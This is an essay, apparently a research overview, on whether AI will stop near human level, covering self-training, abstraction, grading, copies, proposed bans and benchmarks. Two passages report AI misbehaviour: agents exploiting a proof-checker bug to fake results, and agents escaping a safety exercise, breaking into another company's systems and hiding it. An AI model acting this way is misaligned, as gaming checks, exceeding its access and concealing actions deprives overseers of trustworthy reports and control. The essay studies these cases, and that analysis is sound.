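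Yue and colleagues seem to have been right about the fairly short training they examined. But making a model more reliable at steps it could already do occasionally can let it complete proofs that were practically out of its reach. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so no one would ever see it succeed. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes the proof about 60% of the time.

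### When models learn from their own output

This differs from simply feeding a model its own writing because the output is checked. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* on what happens in the simpler case, which they called model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Later models got worse at predicting real text, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

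Rare things disappear first. For example, a word that makes up one in a thousand words of the original text will be missing from 37% of thousand-word samples. A model trained only on one of those samples may never produce the word, and then no later generation can learn it. Small errors in each model also pass to the next and accumulate.

Keeping some real data prevents most of the damage. In Shumailov's experiment, the models deteriorated much less when training for each generation also included a tenth of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that developers don't usually throw away old data when they add new data. Using a simple statistical model, they showed that error grows steadily with each generation if synthetic data replaces the old data, but stays below a fixed limit if synthetic data is added to the old data.

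That stops a model from getting worse but doesn't make it better. To improve, the model needs new data that is better than what it would have written unaided. Genewein and colleagues suggest that extra computation can supply such data, much as search did for AlphaZero. The model thinks for a long time and keeps the best results, and the next model learns to produce them quickly. They add that millions of users steadily supply developers with problems just beyond what the present model can do. For work that computers can check or simulate, they therefore expect the shortage of data to slow progress but not stop it.

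### The abstraction barrier

There may be a deeper limit than the amount of data. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because something that experiences the world must first turn it into symbols. Current models learn concepts such as "force" and "causality" from people who had already done this. If he is right, a model could remember more human ideas than any person and recombine them faster, but it could never discover a new basic concept. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and think it could keep any single AI at about human level, though large groups of AIs might still go further.

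They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with all of it reflecting the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model trained only on human work up to 1660 very likely couldn't produce general relativity, but neither could anyone alive in 1660. People took about 250 years to get there, building instruments and passing on their results. Failing at something no individual has ever done doesn't show that a model is limited to the level of an individual. A fairer test would give the model the same instruments and time, or ask it for only the next step.

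*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) examines the next step. Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, distinguishes deduction (working out what follows from a rule) and induction (inferring a rule from many cases) from abduction (proposing a new explanation for something puzzling). He thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of abduction. Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its starting assumptions from anything. Zahavy proposes that AI needs realistic simulations of the physical world to provide the sensory grounding that text lacks.

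*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes a case that challenges the view that such leaps need a body. Max Planck proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts after finding a contradiction in the mathematics of the existing theory, without any new sensory experience. But the paper also warns that a good hypothesis from a model doesn't prove that the model reasoned this way, since it may be repeating a pattern from explanations people had already written.

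*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) distinguishes two claims. The first is that the reasoner itself must interact with the world, which one clear counterexample would refute. The second is only that the reasoner's concepts must come originally from creatures with bodies. Language models already meet that condition, because they learn from what such creatures wrote. Lerchner's barrier is a serious obstacle only if some version of the first claim holds, or if the inherited concepts eventually prove too few.

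### Models that know only the past

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on everything written up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Asking a modern model to pretend it lacks later knowledge doesn't work because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, that knowledge still affects its answers. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers asked leading models to reason entirely within Aristotle's physics. All fifteen attempts had the right structure, but nine reverted to Newton's ideas.

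Several groups have therefore built models from old text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They gave it a few examples of programs in Python, a language that didn't exist for another sixty years, and asked it to write new ones. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved a few. Every correct program was a single line or a small change to an example. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Among models of this kind, performance improved slowly but steadily with size.

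Results in physics have been weaker. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), Zhang (2026) reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. No answer developed this idea further, and most merely imitated the language of the period.

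Even the occasional success is hard to interpret, because modern facts leak into old text through misdated documents and later editors' footnotes. Levine and colleagues' model, for example, contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, but a model's failure to recall later events proves little unless it can recall earlier ones.

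The failures are hard to interpret because these models are tiny. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, talkie took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, and GPT-6 Astra took roughly 46,000 times as much. Talkie's builders found that, for the same compute, a model trained on raw machine scans of old books achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the scans raised this to about 70%. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. No one expected the original ChatGPT to discover general relativity, even though its training data included modern physics. Hassabis's test may never be possible at the scale of today's best models, because people didn't write enough before 1911.

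Experiments with modern models avoid the shortage of old text, and some of them support the sceptics. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two theories was a true reinterpretation of the evidence, using cases such as Einstein against Lorentz on relativity. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, after the researchers disguised them. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% either way, apparently because it recognised the formula. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong.

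In 2026, however, models settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. The text they learned from can't have contained the solutions, so AI can do more than repeat what people already know. Lerchner's claim is narrower, though, and a proof can be new without containing a new basic concept. Mullainathan called one of these results, the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small abstractions of its own. He added that it had still built on ideas already in the literature. Most human mathematicians do the same, so if there is a barrier, it lies between that kind of work and a few historic leaps that few people have ever made.

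Mathematics is also unusually kind to machines, since a computer can check a formal proof and nobody has to wait for an experiment.

### Who grades work that no person can check?

Any system that goes beyond its evidence will sometimes be wrong. Statisticians use the Good–Turing rule to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 30 of them belong to species she saw only once, the chance that the next bird is a species she hasn't recorded is about 3%. Earlier researchers applied the rule to facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data and derived a minimum rate at which the model will invent falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) extends the theory to discoveries, arguing that the same one-off facts drive them too. If that is right, developers can't simply train a model to stop inventing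 falsehoods and keep its discoveries, so someone or something has to sort one from the other.

Separating correct answers from wrong ones gets harder as the problems get harder. If a grader accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, then 99% of the answers it accepts are correct when the model is right half the time. But when the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, the grader accepts ten wrong answers for every correct one. A model trained on those accepted answers would mostly learn to produce wrong answers that get past the grader.

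Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall progress once AI outperforms the people who judge it. It hardly arises for tasks where checking an answer is far easier than finding one. For example, anyone can confirm that two large numbers are the factors of a third by multiplying them. In contests such as chess, matches between systems can show which is better. A problem-setter can also build a problem around a solution it already knows and see whether the solver finds it. But being superhuman at a collection of such tasks isn't general superintelligence, and nobody knows how to design a practical test for general superintelligence.

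The alternative is to judge AI by open-ended results, such as whether a drug works or a theory predicts the outcome of the next experiment. These results don't depend on how intelligent the grader is. But they are few and can take years to arrive, which makes them impractical for a training method that needs millions of graded attempts.

Automatic graders are quick but have flaws that AI systems can exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. When the problems got too difficult, one agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick. Several others objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment think the objectors could have contained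 the cheating if they had had the power to punish it or call in a human. Giving AI referees that power would help only if they could resist persuasion by the agents they judge.

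## Is there any reason for AI to stop at human level in particular?

Energy, chips and hard mathematics all limit what AI can do, but those limits have no particular connection to human ability. A shortage of chips could stop AI far above the best human expert or well below an average adult. AI would stop near human level only if a limit happened to fall there or if something about people caused it to. Learning from human work was one possible cause, and several writers have proposed others.

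### Can people already understand everything?

In his podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Patel asked Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch argued from the theory of computation that the brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He concluded that a machine could outdo people only in speed and memory, and that people could use the same technology to increase their own.

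The astronomer Martin Rees thinks some ideas may be closed to us, as quantum mechanics is closed to apes. Deutsch replies that if grasping such an idea took a special piece of brain, that piece would be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do its job for anyone who lacked it. He thinks people and AI can reach exactly the same explanations, and that this ability comes all at once. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage in which he expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality" and denies that better chatbots are a path towards it.

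Time and memory are very large exceptions, though. A person with a pencil could in principle work out a language model's next token, because every step is simple arithmetic. But at one operation a second without a break, a single token from the 10-billion-parameter model described earlier would take 634 years. Deutsch accepts that people could not solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe.

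Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and have trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that faulty hardware can't explain a group that large, so the difference must be in what they have learned and wanted to learn. Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as when people take the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat such twins alike in some way nobody has measured. That's possible, but it's simpler to suppose, as Patel does, that people's brains differ in ways that affect their thinking.

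Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't limit AI to today's human level. It allows an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than any person and remembers every book. People could keep up only by speeding up their brains, which nobody knows how to do. If they managed it, they would be far above today's human level too.

### Is there a scale to exceed?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that there is a single human level at which AI could stop. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence consists of many different abilities. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Two centuries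 after the industrial revolution, machines can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

One mind can exceed another even if intelligence has no single scale. A pupil who gets higher marks than another in every subject is ahead, however much weight each subject gets. On If Anyone Builds It, their book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Kelly that intelligence has no single scale. They also accept that AI may hit plateaus, but see no reason for one to fall close to the human range.

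Kelly's trade-offs apply when resources are fixed. A hiker with a full rucksack must leave out food to carry more water, but one with a bigger rucksack can carry more of both. In the same way, an AI with more computing power can improve at several things at once. It can also pass a sum to a calculator program or a chess position to a chess engine, so the user gets a specialist's answer from what looks like one system. Kelly expects such combinations to exceed us in many dimensions, but not all. Today's AI systems, which are strong at some tasks and weak at others, still fit his prediction, though their weaknesses can disappear quickly.

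Kelly also asks "Why can't we be at the maximum?", since everything else in physics seems to be finite. Intelligence may well be finite too, but people can't be at the maximum in every dimension, because Google's memory is beyond ours, as Kelly himself says. The average person can't be at the maximum either, because some people with the same kind of brain are much more able. The most able person who ever lived was the best of roughly 100 billion, and a larger population would probably have produced someone a little better. People may be close to the limit at some particular tasks, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, but that would not hold AI back at other tasks.

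### Could the builders' own ability be the limit?

AI might stop near human level because humans are doing the research. As AI approaches the ability of its builders, they may find it harder to see how to improve it. If a more able species were doing the work, its AI might stall at that species' level instead. This explanation doesn't require anything special about the human brain.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a strong version of this claim in 2017, writing that no intelligent entity we know of has ever designed anything smarter than itself. The blog post *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (Morning Coffee, 2026) quotes him and calls the argument circular. It replies that Anthropic's staff have together built a system that exceeds each of them in many fields, and that intelligence has always grown through teams.

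Chollet had little evidence to begin with, because only one species has ever tried to build intelligence, and it had been trying for about sixty years. Evolution also produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. Training resembles evolution in that builders don't have to understand an ability to produce it, as long as they can tell better results from worse ones. AlphaZero's programmers could not have beaten it at Go, but they wrote the rule by which it learned.

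That condition does give the argument some force, because the evaluation problem could stall training somewhat above the level of the human judges. But AI as able as its builders could join them, and a larger research team may get past an obstacle that stopped a smaller one. (Whether AI could speed up its own development in this way depends partly on the supply of chips.)

### Can people with better tools stay ahead?

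An engineering student with a laptop can solve problems that a whole office of engineers could not have solved in 1900. As people's tools improve, the level that AI has to beat rises. This is why Genewein and colleagues limit the experts in their definition of superintelligence to the technology of 2010.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a second definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if adding a large group of people would not improve its work. This could be much harder to meet, because people might still contribute something useful long after AI had passed every unaided expert. They prefer the first definition because they worry that the second could lead readers to conclude that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

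How long people can improve an AI's work depends on how often they are right when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI drafts contracts and gets one clause in 20 wrong. A lawyer who catches half of those errors makes the contracts much better. But if the AI improves until it gets only one clause in 10,000 wrong, and the lawyer mistakenly "corrects" one good clause in 1,000, she adds about ten errors for every one she could remove, so the contracts would be better without her review. Better AI tools let people achieve more, but they don't keep AI at human level.

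### Limits on brains that machines escape

In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, argues against a stop at human level, starting with how human brains evolved. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a much wider pelvis would make it harder to walk upright. The brain also uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, which our ancestors had to get from food. An AI developer, by contrast, can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

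MIRI adds that humans are a young species and evolution has so far produced very few of the possible designs for intelligent minds. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, fewer than 500 generations, so evolution has had little time to adapt the brain to anything that civilisation requires, including mathematics. *Human-level is not the limit* describes people as just the first generally intelligent system that worked. If so, we'd expect human ability to be near the minimum needed for science, because the first species to reach that minimum would start building a civilisation long before it evolved much further.

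This is a good reason to think that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how much better. Bigger heads might not help much, for example. Patel mentions a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ, so size accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people. (Everyone's skull is fairly similar in size, though, so this says little about a brain ten times larger.)

Some comparisons between brains and chips also exaggerate the machine's advantage. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, but a language model needs billions of operations to produce each token. At 50 tokens a second, it writes about 37 words a second, while a person speaks about two and a half. Being 15 times faster is still a large advantage. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that minds much more intelligent than ours could also learn from less evidence,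 and that the theoretical limits on this are very high.

Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that increase as computers improve. An AI can take in several books in seconds, and with more hardware it can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move to a newer computer, or stop for years and resume where it left off. Copying is probably the most important advantage economically, because a developer needs to train an AI only once, while a hospital that needs a thousand more surgeons must train a thousand people for a decade or more.

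Copies of an AI can also share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies each spend a day helping different customers, then overnight merge what they learned. Each would start the next morning with a thousand days of experience, or nearly three years. Developers already do something like this during training, when many chips process different data and average the resulting corrections to the model. Released models mostly don't keep learning this way.

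An AI can draw wrong conclusions from shared records of experience. For example, a doctor might give a strong drug only to patients who look very ill, without mentioning in her notes how they looked. An AI that learns from the notes will see that patients who got the drug died more often, and may wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful. Genewein and colleagues warn that a learner watching another agent's decisions may not see the information it needs to make its own. They also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people developed deep, compact ideas because they communicate so slowly. A machine that can send and receive everything might never need to form them.

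Deutsch could accept almost everything on the list, since it consists mainly of speed, memory and numbers. But these affect which ideas a person can use. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need 76 years to read an argument ten billion words long. A machine that could read and remember all of it would, for practical purposes, understand something that no person could.

### A million copies of one person

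Even if no AI ever became more able than one person, developers could still run many copies. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become a million in just over two years.

In their definition of superintelligence, the experts have ten years, so 30,000 of them would do 300,000 years of work. The million copies do 33 times as much in one year, so they could waste 97% of their effort and still match the experts.

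But copies can't all work at once on steps that depend on each other. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 years, and ten of those years are steps that must be done in order. If the rest divides perfectly, 30,000 experts would finish in ten years and 12 days. A million copies working at human speed would still need just over ten years. At ten times human speed, they would finish in about one year, so almost all of their advantage over the experts comes from speed rather than numbers.

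Coordination takes time as well. If a million copies each write a 300-word report, a human manager would need more than two years of non-stop reading to finish them. A copy that reads a 100,000-word book every second would need 50 minutes. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI organisations could have far fewer layers of management, with an AI chief executive in direct contact with every worker. But reading 300 million words is easier than weighing them together. If the chief executive can't hold all the reports in working memory, other copies will have to summarise them, and some important details will get lost, as they do in human companies.

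AI agents can already coordinate in large numbers, though not always on what people want. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

The copies' lack of diversity may be a bigger problem than coordination. Like doctors who learned the same mistake from the same textbook, identical copies tend to make the same errors. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, then averaging n copies is only as good as averaging

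n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a million copies are worth about five independent advisers, and adding another million makes practically no difference.

Human organisations also benefit from specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, because the "specialists" may be one general model with different instructions. Developers could train one copy of a model in law and another in chemistry, then duplicate both. Nobody yet knows how much a group of AIs would gain from such specialisation.

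It also matters which person the AI matches. A million copies of the best living chemist would do extraordinary research, while the same number of copies of a median adult would be good at sorting documents and answering letters but might make little progress in chemistry until some of them had learned it. Deutsch would expect them to be able to learn it, and only one would have to, because that one could then be copied exactly.

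Such a collective could count as a superintelligence under Genewein and colleagues' definition, which allows a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, none of them a genius, but it would have to outperform the experts at virtually everything. If the copies were at expert level, it would probably do so in software and much of mathematics, where work is often easy to divide and computers can check the results. It might fail where progress depends on an idea that no copy can have, which could happen if the abstraction barrier is real. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups could handle most research or only a fairly narrow set of tasks. If groups could handle most research, a human-level limit on every individual AI would do little to limit AI as a whole.

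### Stopping by law

Governments could also impose a stop. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. In the United States, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement in a draft bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres.

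In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published before the bill, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced later that month instead covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An AI exactly as able as people would therefore have been illegal under the summary's definition but not under the bill's.

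Both versions have a second test, which covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This test is based on danger and doesn't mention human level, so an AI could meet it while being worse than people at most things. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

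A regulator would have to decide which humans to compare AI with. If it chose the median person, the law would ban something close to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, which is far below their standard for superintelligence. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a domain. Suppose an AI beats people at mathematics and programming but not at memory, planning or social understanding. It wins in two of five domains and is legal. If the regulator splits mathematics into algebra, geometry, statistics and calculus, the same AI wins in five of eight and is banned.

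The bill also bans any AI with one or more of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this would outlaw existing systems. It quotes the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can already automate research to build better AI. If the sponsors are right about today's models, their bill would stop AI below its present level, whether or not that level is human. In November Casar suggested a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly builds better AI. That law would restrict a method of development, so nobody would have to define human level to enforce it.

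Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence. Stan reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had set rules. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 94 times that many. But if better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds each year, developers could match GPT-6 Astra while staying below the threshold in a little over four years. They could also get better results from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer.

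A national law would bind only one country, so the proposal also directs the United States to seek international agreements. Genewein and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on common rules while they compete economically and militarily. Even a worldwide ban would need a rule about copies. If regulators tested one copy at a time, they could approve an AI because it was no more capable than a person, and its owner could then run a million copies.

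## What happened when machines reached human level at particular tasks?

Machines have been passing people at narrow tasks since the 1990s. In chess, where the measurements are best, progress did not slow as machines caught up with the best players. It should have slowed if something about human level held machines back.

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, looked up when machines first matched human beginners, and later the best humans, at several tasks.

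| Task | Level of a human beginner | Level of the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Sorting pictures | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

In the video game StarCraft, machines took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level.

The dates when draughts programs reached beginner and champion level are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner level from a television broadcast in which Arthur Samuel showed a program that could probably beat novices. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw, and it never beat him in a completed match.

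The range of human skill is easier to measure in chess because players have Elo ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but that was a single match, so AI Impacts dates the point when programs passed the best human players to 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902 and Kasparov's best was 2851. By 2020 the top program had reached 3558. Programs gained about 43 points a year while they were within the human range and about 47 a year in the fourteen years after they passed it. Ratings for programs come mostly from games against other programs, so they don't match human ratings exactly, but there is no sign that progress paused at human level.

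Go programs didn't pause at human level either. Grace notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version could win 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten him.

### How wide is the human range?

The table shows machines taking decades to cross the human range, which suggests that the range is wide, at least in games. Yudkowsky and others have argued that a dull person and a genius are close together on any scale that also includes mice and superintelligences, which would mean that machines should cross the range quickly. In chess, however, 2,082 Elo points separate a beginner from Carlsen, about three times the gap between Carlsen and the best program of 2020. By the Elo formula, the beginner could expect to score about one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen.

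Picture sorting looks like an exception because machines crossed the human range quickly, but the top of that range was set by someone with little practice. The task was to name what a photograph showed, with five guesses allowed, from a thousand categories in a collection called ImageNet. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set beginner level at 81%, the median score of five people who tried it. For the top level, it used an annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures and scored 94.9%. Nobody spends a career on this task, as the best players do with chess. If the best chess player in the world had practised for only a few weeks, machines would have crossed the human range in chess much sooner too.

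How long machines spend in the range also depends on how fast they are improving, so even a wide range can be crossed quickly. If computing power doubled every two years during the 49 years that chess took, it increased about 24-million-fold. At the fivefold annual growth of recent training runs, the same increase would take about ten and a half years. This is only an illustration, because chess programs also gained from better methods. The version of AlphaGo that learned without human games went from random moves to superhuman play in days.

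### Mathematics, software and expert questions in late 2026

In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unresolved for 167 years. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

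No individual mathematician has a record like that, so AI has passed the best expert at proving theorems. It has also solved some problems that the whole profession had failed to solve. But it has not overtaken the profession everywhere, since OpenAI posted no results for about nine in ten of the problems it tried. People also chose which problems the AI worked on.

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long skilled professionals take, that an AI completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. That is about three and a half working days, less than the working week or so given in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). On coding and optimisation tasks,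 the models usually matched or beat the people METR tested.

The people who set these times have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new contractor would, and someone who already knew it would be faster. A model with a 27-hour horizon may still fail at some jobs of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

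The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

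Multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This might make some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already above 30 minutes.

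The coding company Cognition uses a stricter standard in FrontierCode 2.0, which grades software changes by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic reported in November that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so this score doesn't mean the model is half as good as a programmer. Still, AI is clearly far beyond the median person, who can't program, and roughly level with a skilled professional on self-contained jobs. None of these tests compares it with the best programmers or with a team that spends years on one product.

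Humanity's Last Exam has questions at the edge of expert knowledge in many academic fields. The best model in its original paper, from January 2025, scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. No human expert knows enough fields to come close to that score alone, but the specialists who wrote the questions would together score nearly 100%, apart from their own mistakes, because each would answer questions on their own subject.

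### Ceilings that belong to the test

Scores can stop rising because AI has stopped improving, or because the task or test leaves no room for improvement. Draughts is a clear example of a task with such a limit. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and found a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. Even a superintelligence could not beat a player who used it. As AI Impacts notes, a program could still get better at beating opponents who do make mistakes. Chess must have a perfect strategy too, but nobody knows how far today's programs are from it.

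People can find errors in a test's answer key by marking the disputed answers again. ImageNet allowed only one correct label per picture, even when a photograph showed several things or the categories included nearly identical breeds of dog. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* cites a later study that accepted more than one label and separated objects from living things. In that study, the median person scored 99% and the best model 95%. Machines beat people by about half a percentage point in 2015, but that lead may have come partly from guessing which label the answer key listed.

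At the end of 2025, the best single model scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software. Errors in the test don't explain why it stopped there. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the share of faulty questions at 5% to 10%, so a model with perfect knowledge would score about 90% to 95%, and one that scored 98% would probably have learned the test's mistakes. The many models that Epoch AI tried had between them solved 87% of the problems, so more were solvable than any one model managed.

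A benchmark is saturated when the best systems already get nearly everything right, so it can't measure further improvement. METR's earlier tasks came close to this in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were too few long tasks to tell a good model from a very good one. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her January forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

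Saturated tests have to be replaced with harder ones, which cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. If two people attempt each task, METR must pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Testers may run out of affordable ways to measure AI long before it reaches any real ceiling.

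### Do people already forecast about as well as anyone could?

Chance also limits scores. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and nobody can beat that without more information. A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22. Nearly all of the score comes from chance, so a perfect forecaster looks only slightly better than a good one.

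In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people already perform close to the limit set by chance at many important tasks, and that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where calculating speed lets machines far outperform people. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

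Metaculus tests something close to the forecasting claim by comparing ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which are mostly language models with programs that search the news. The questions also cover business, technology and science. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts into one.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed professional forecasters by 20.03 points a question. Metaculus found that the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

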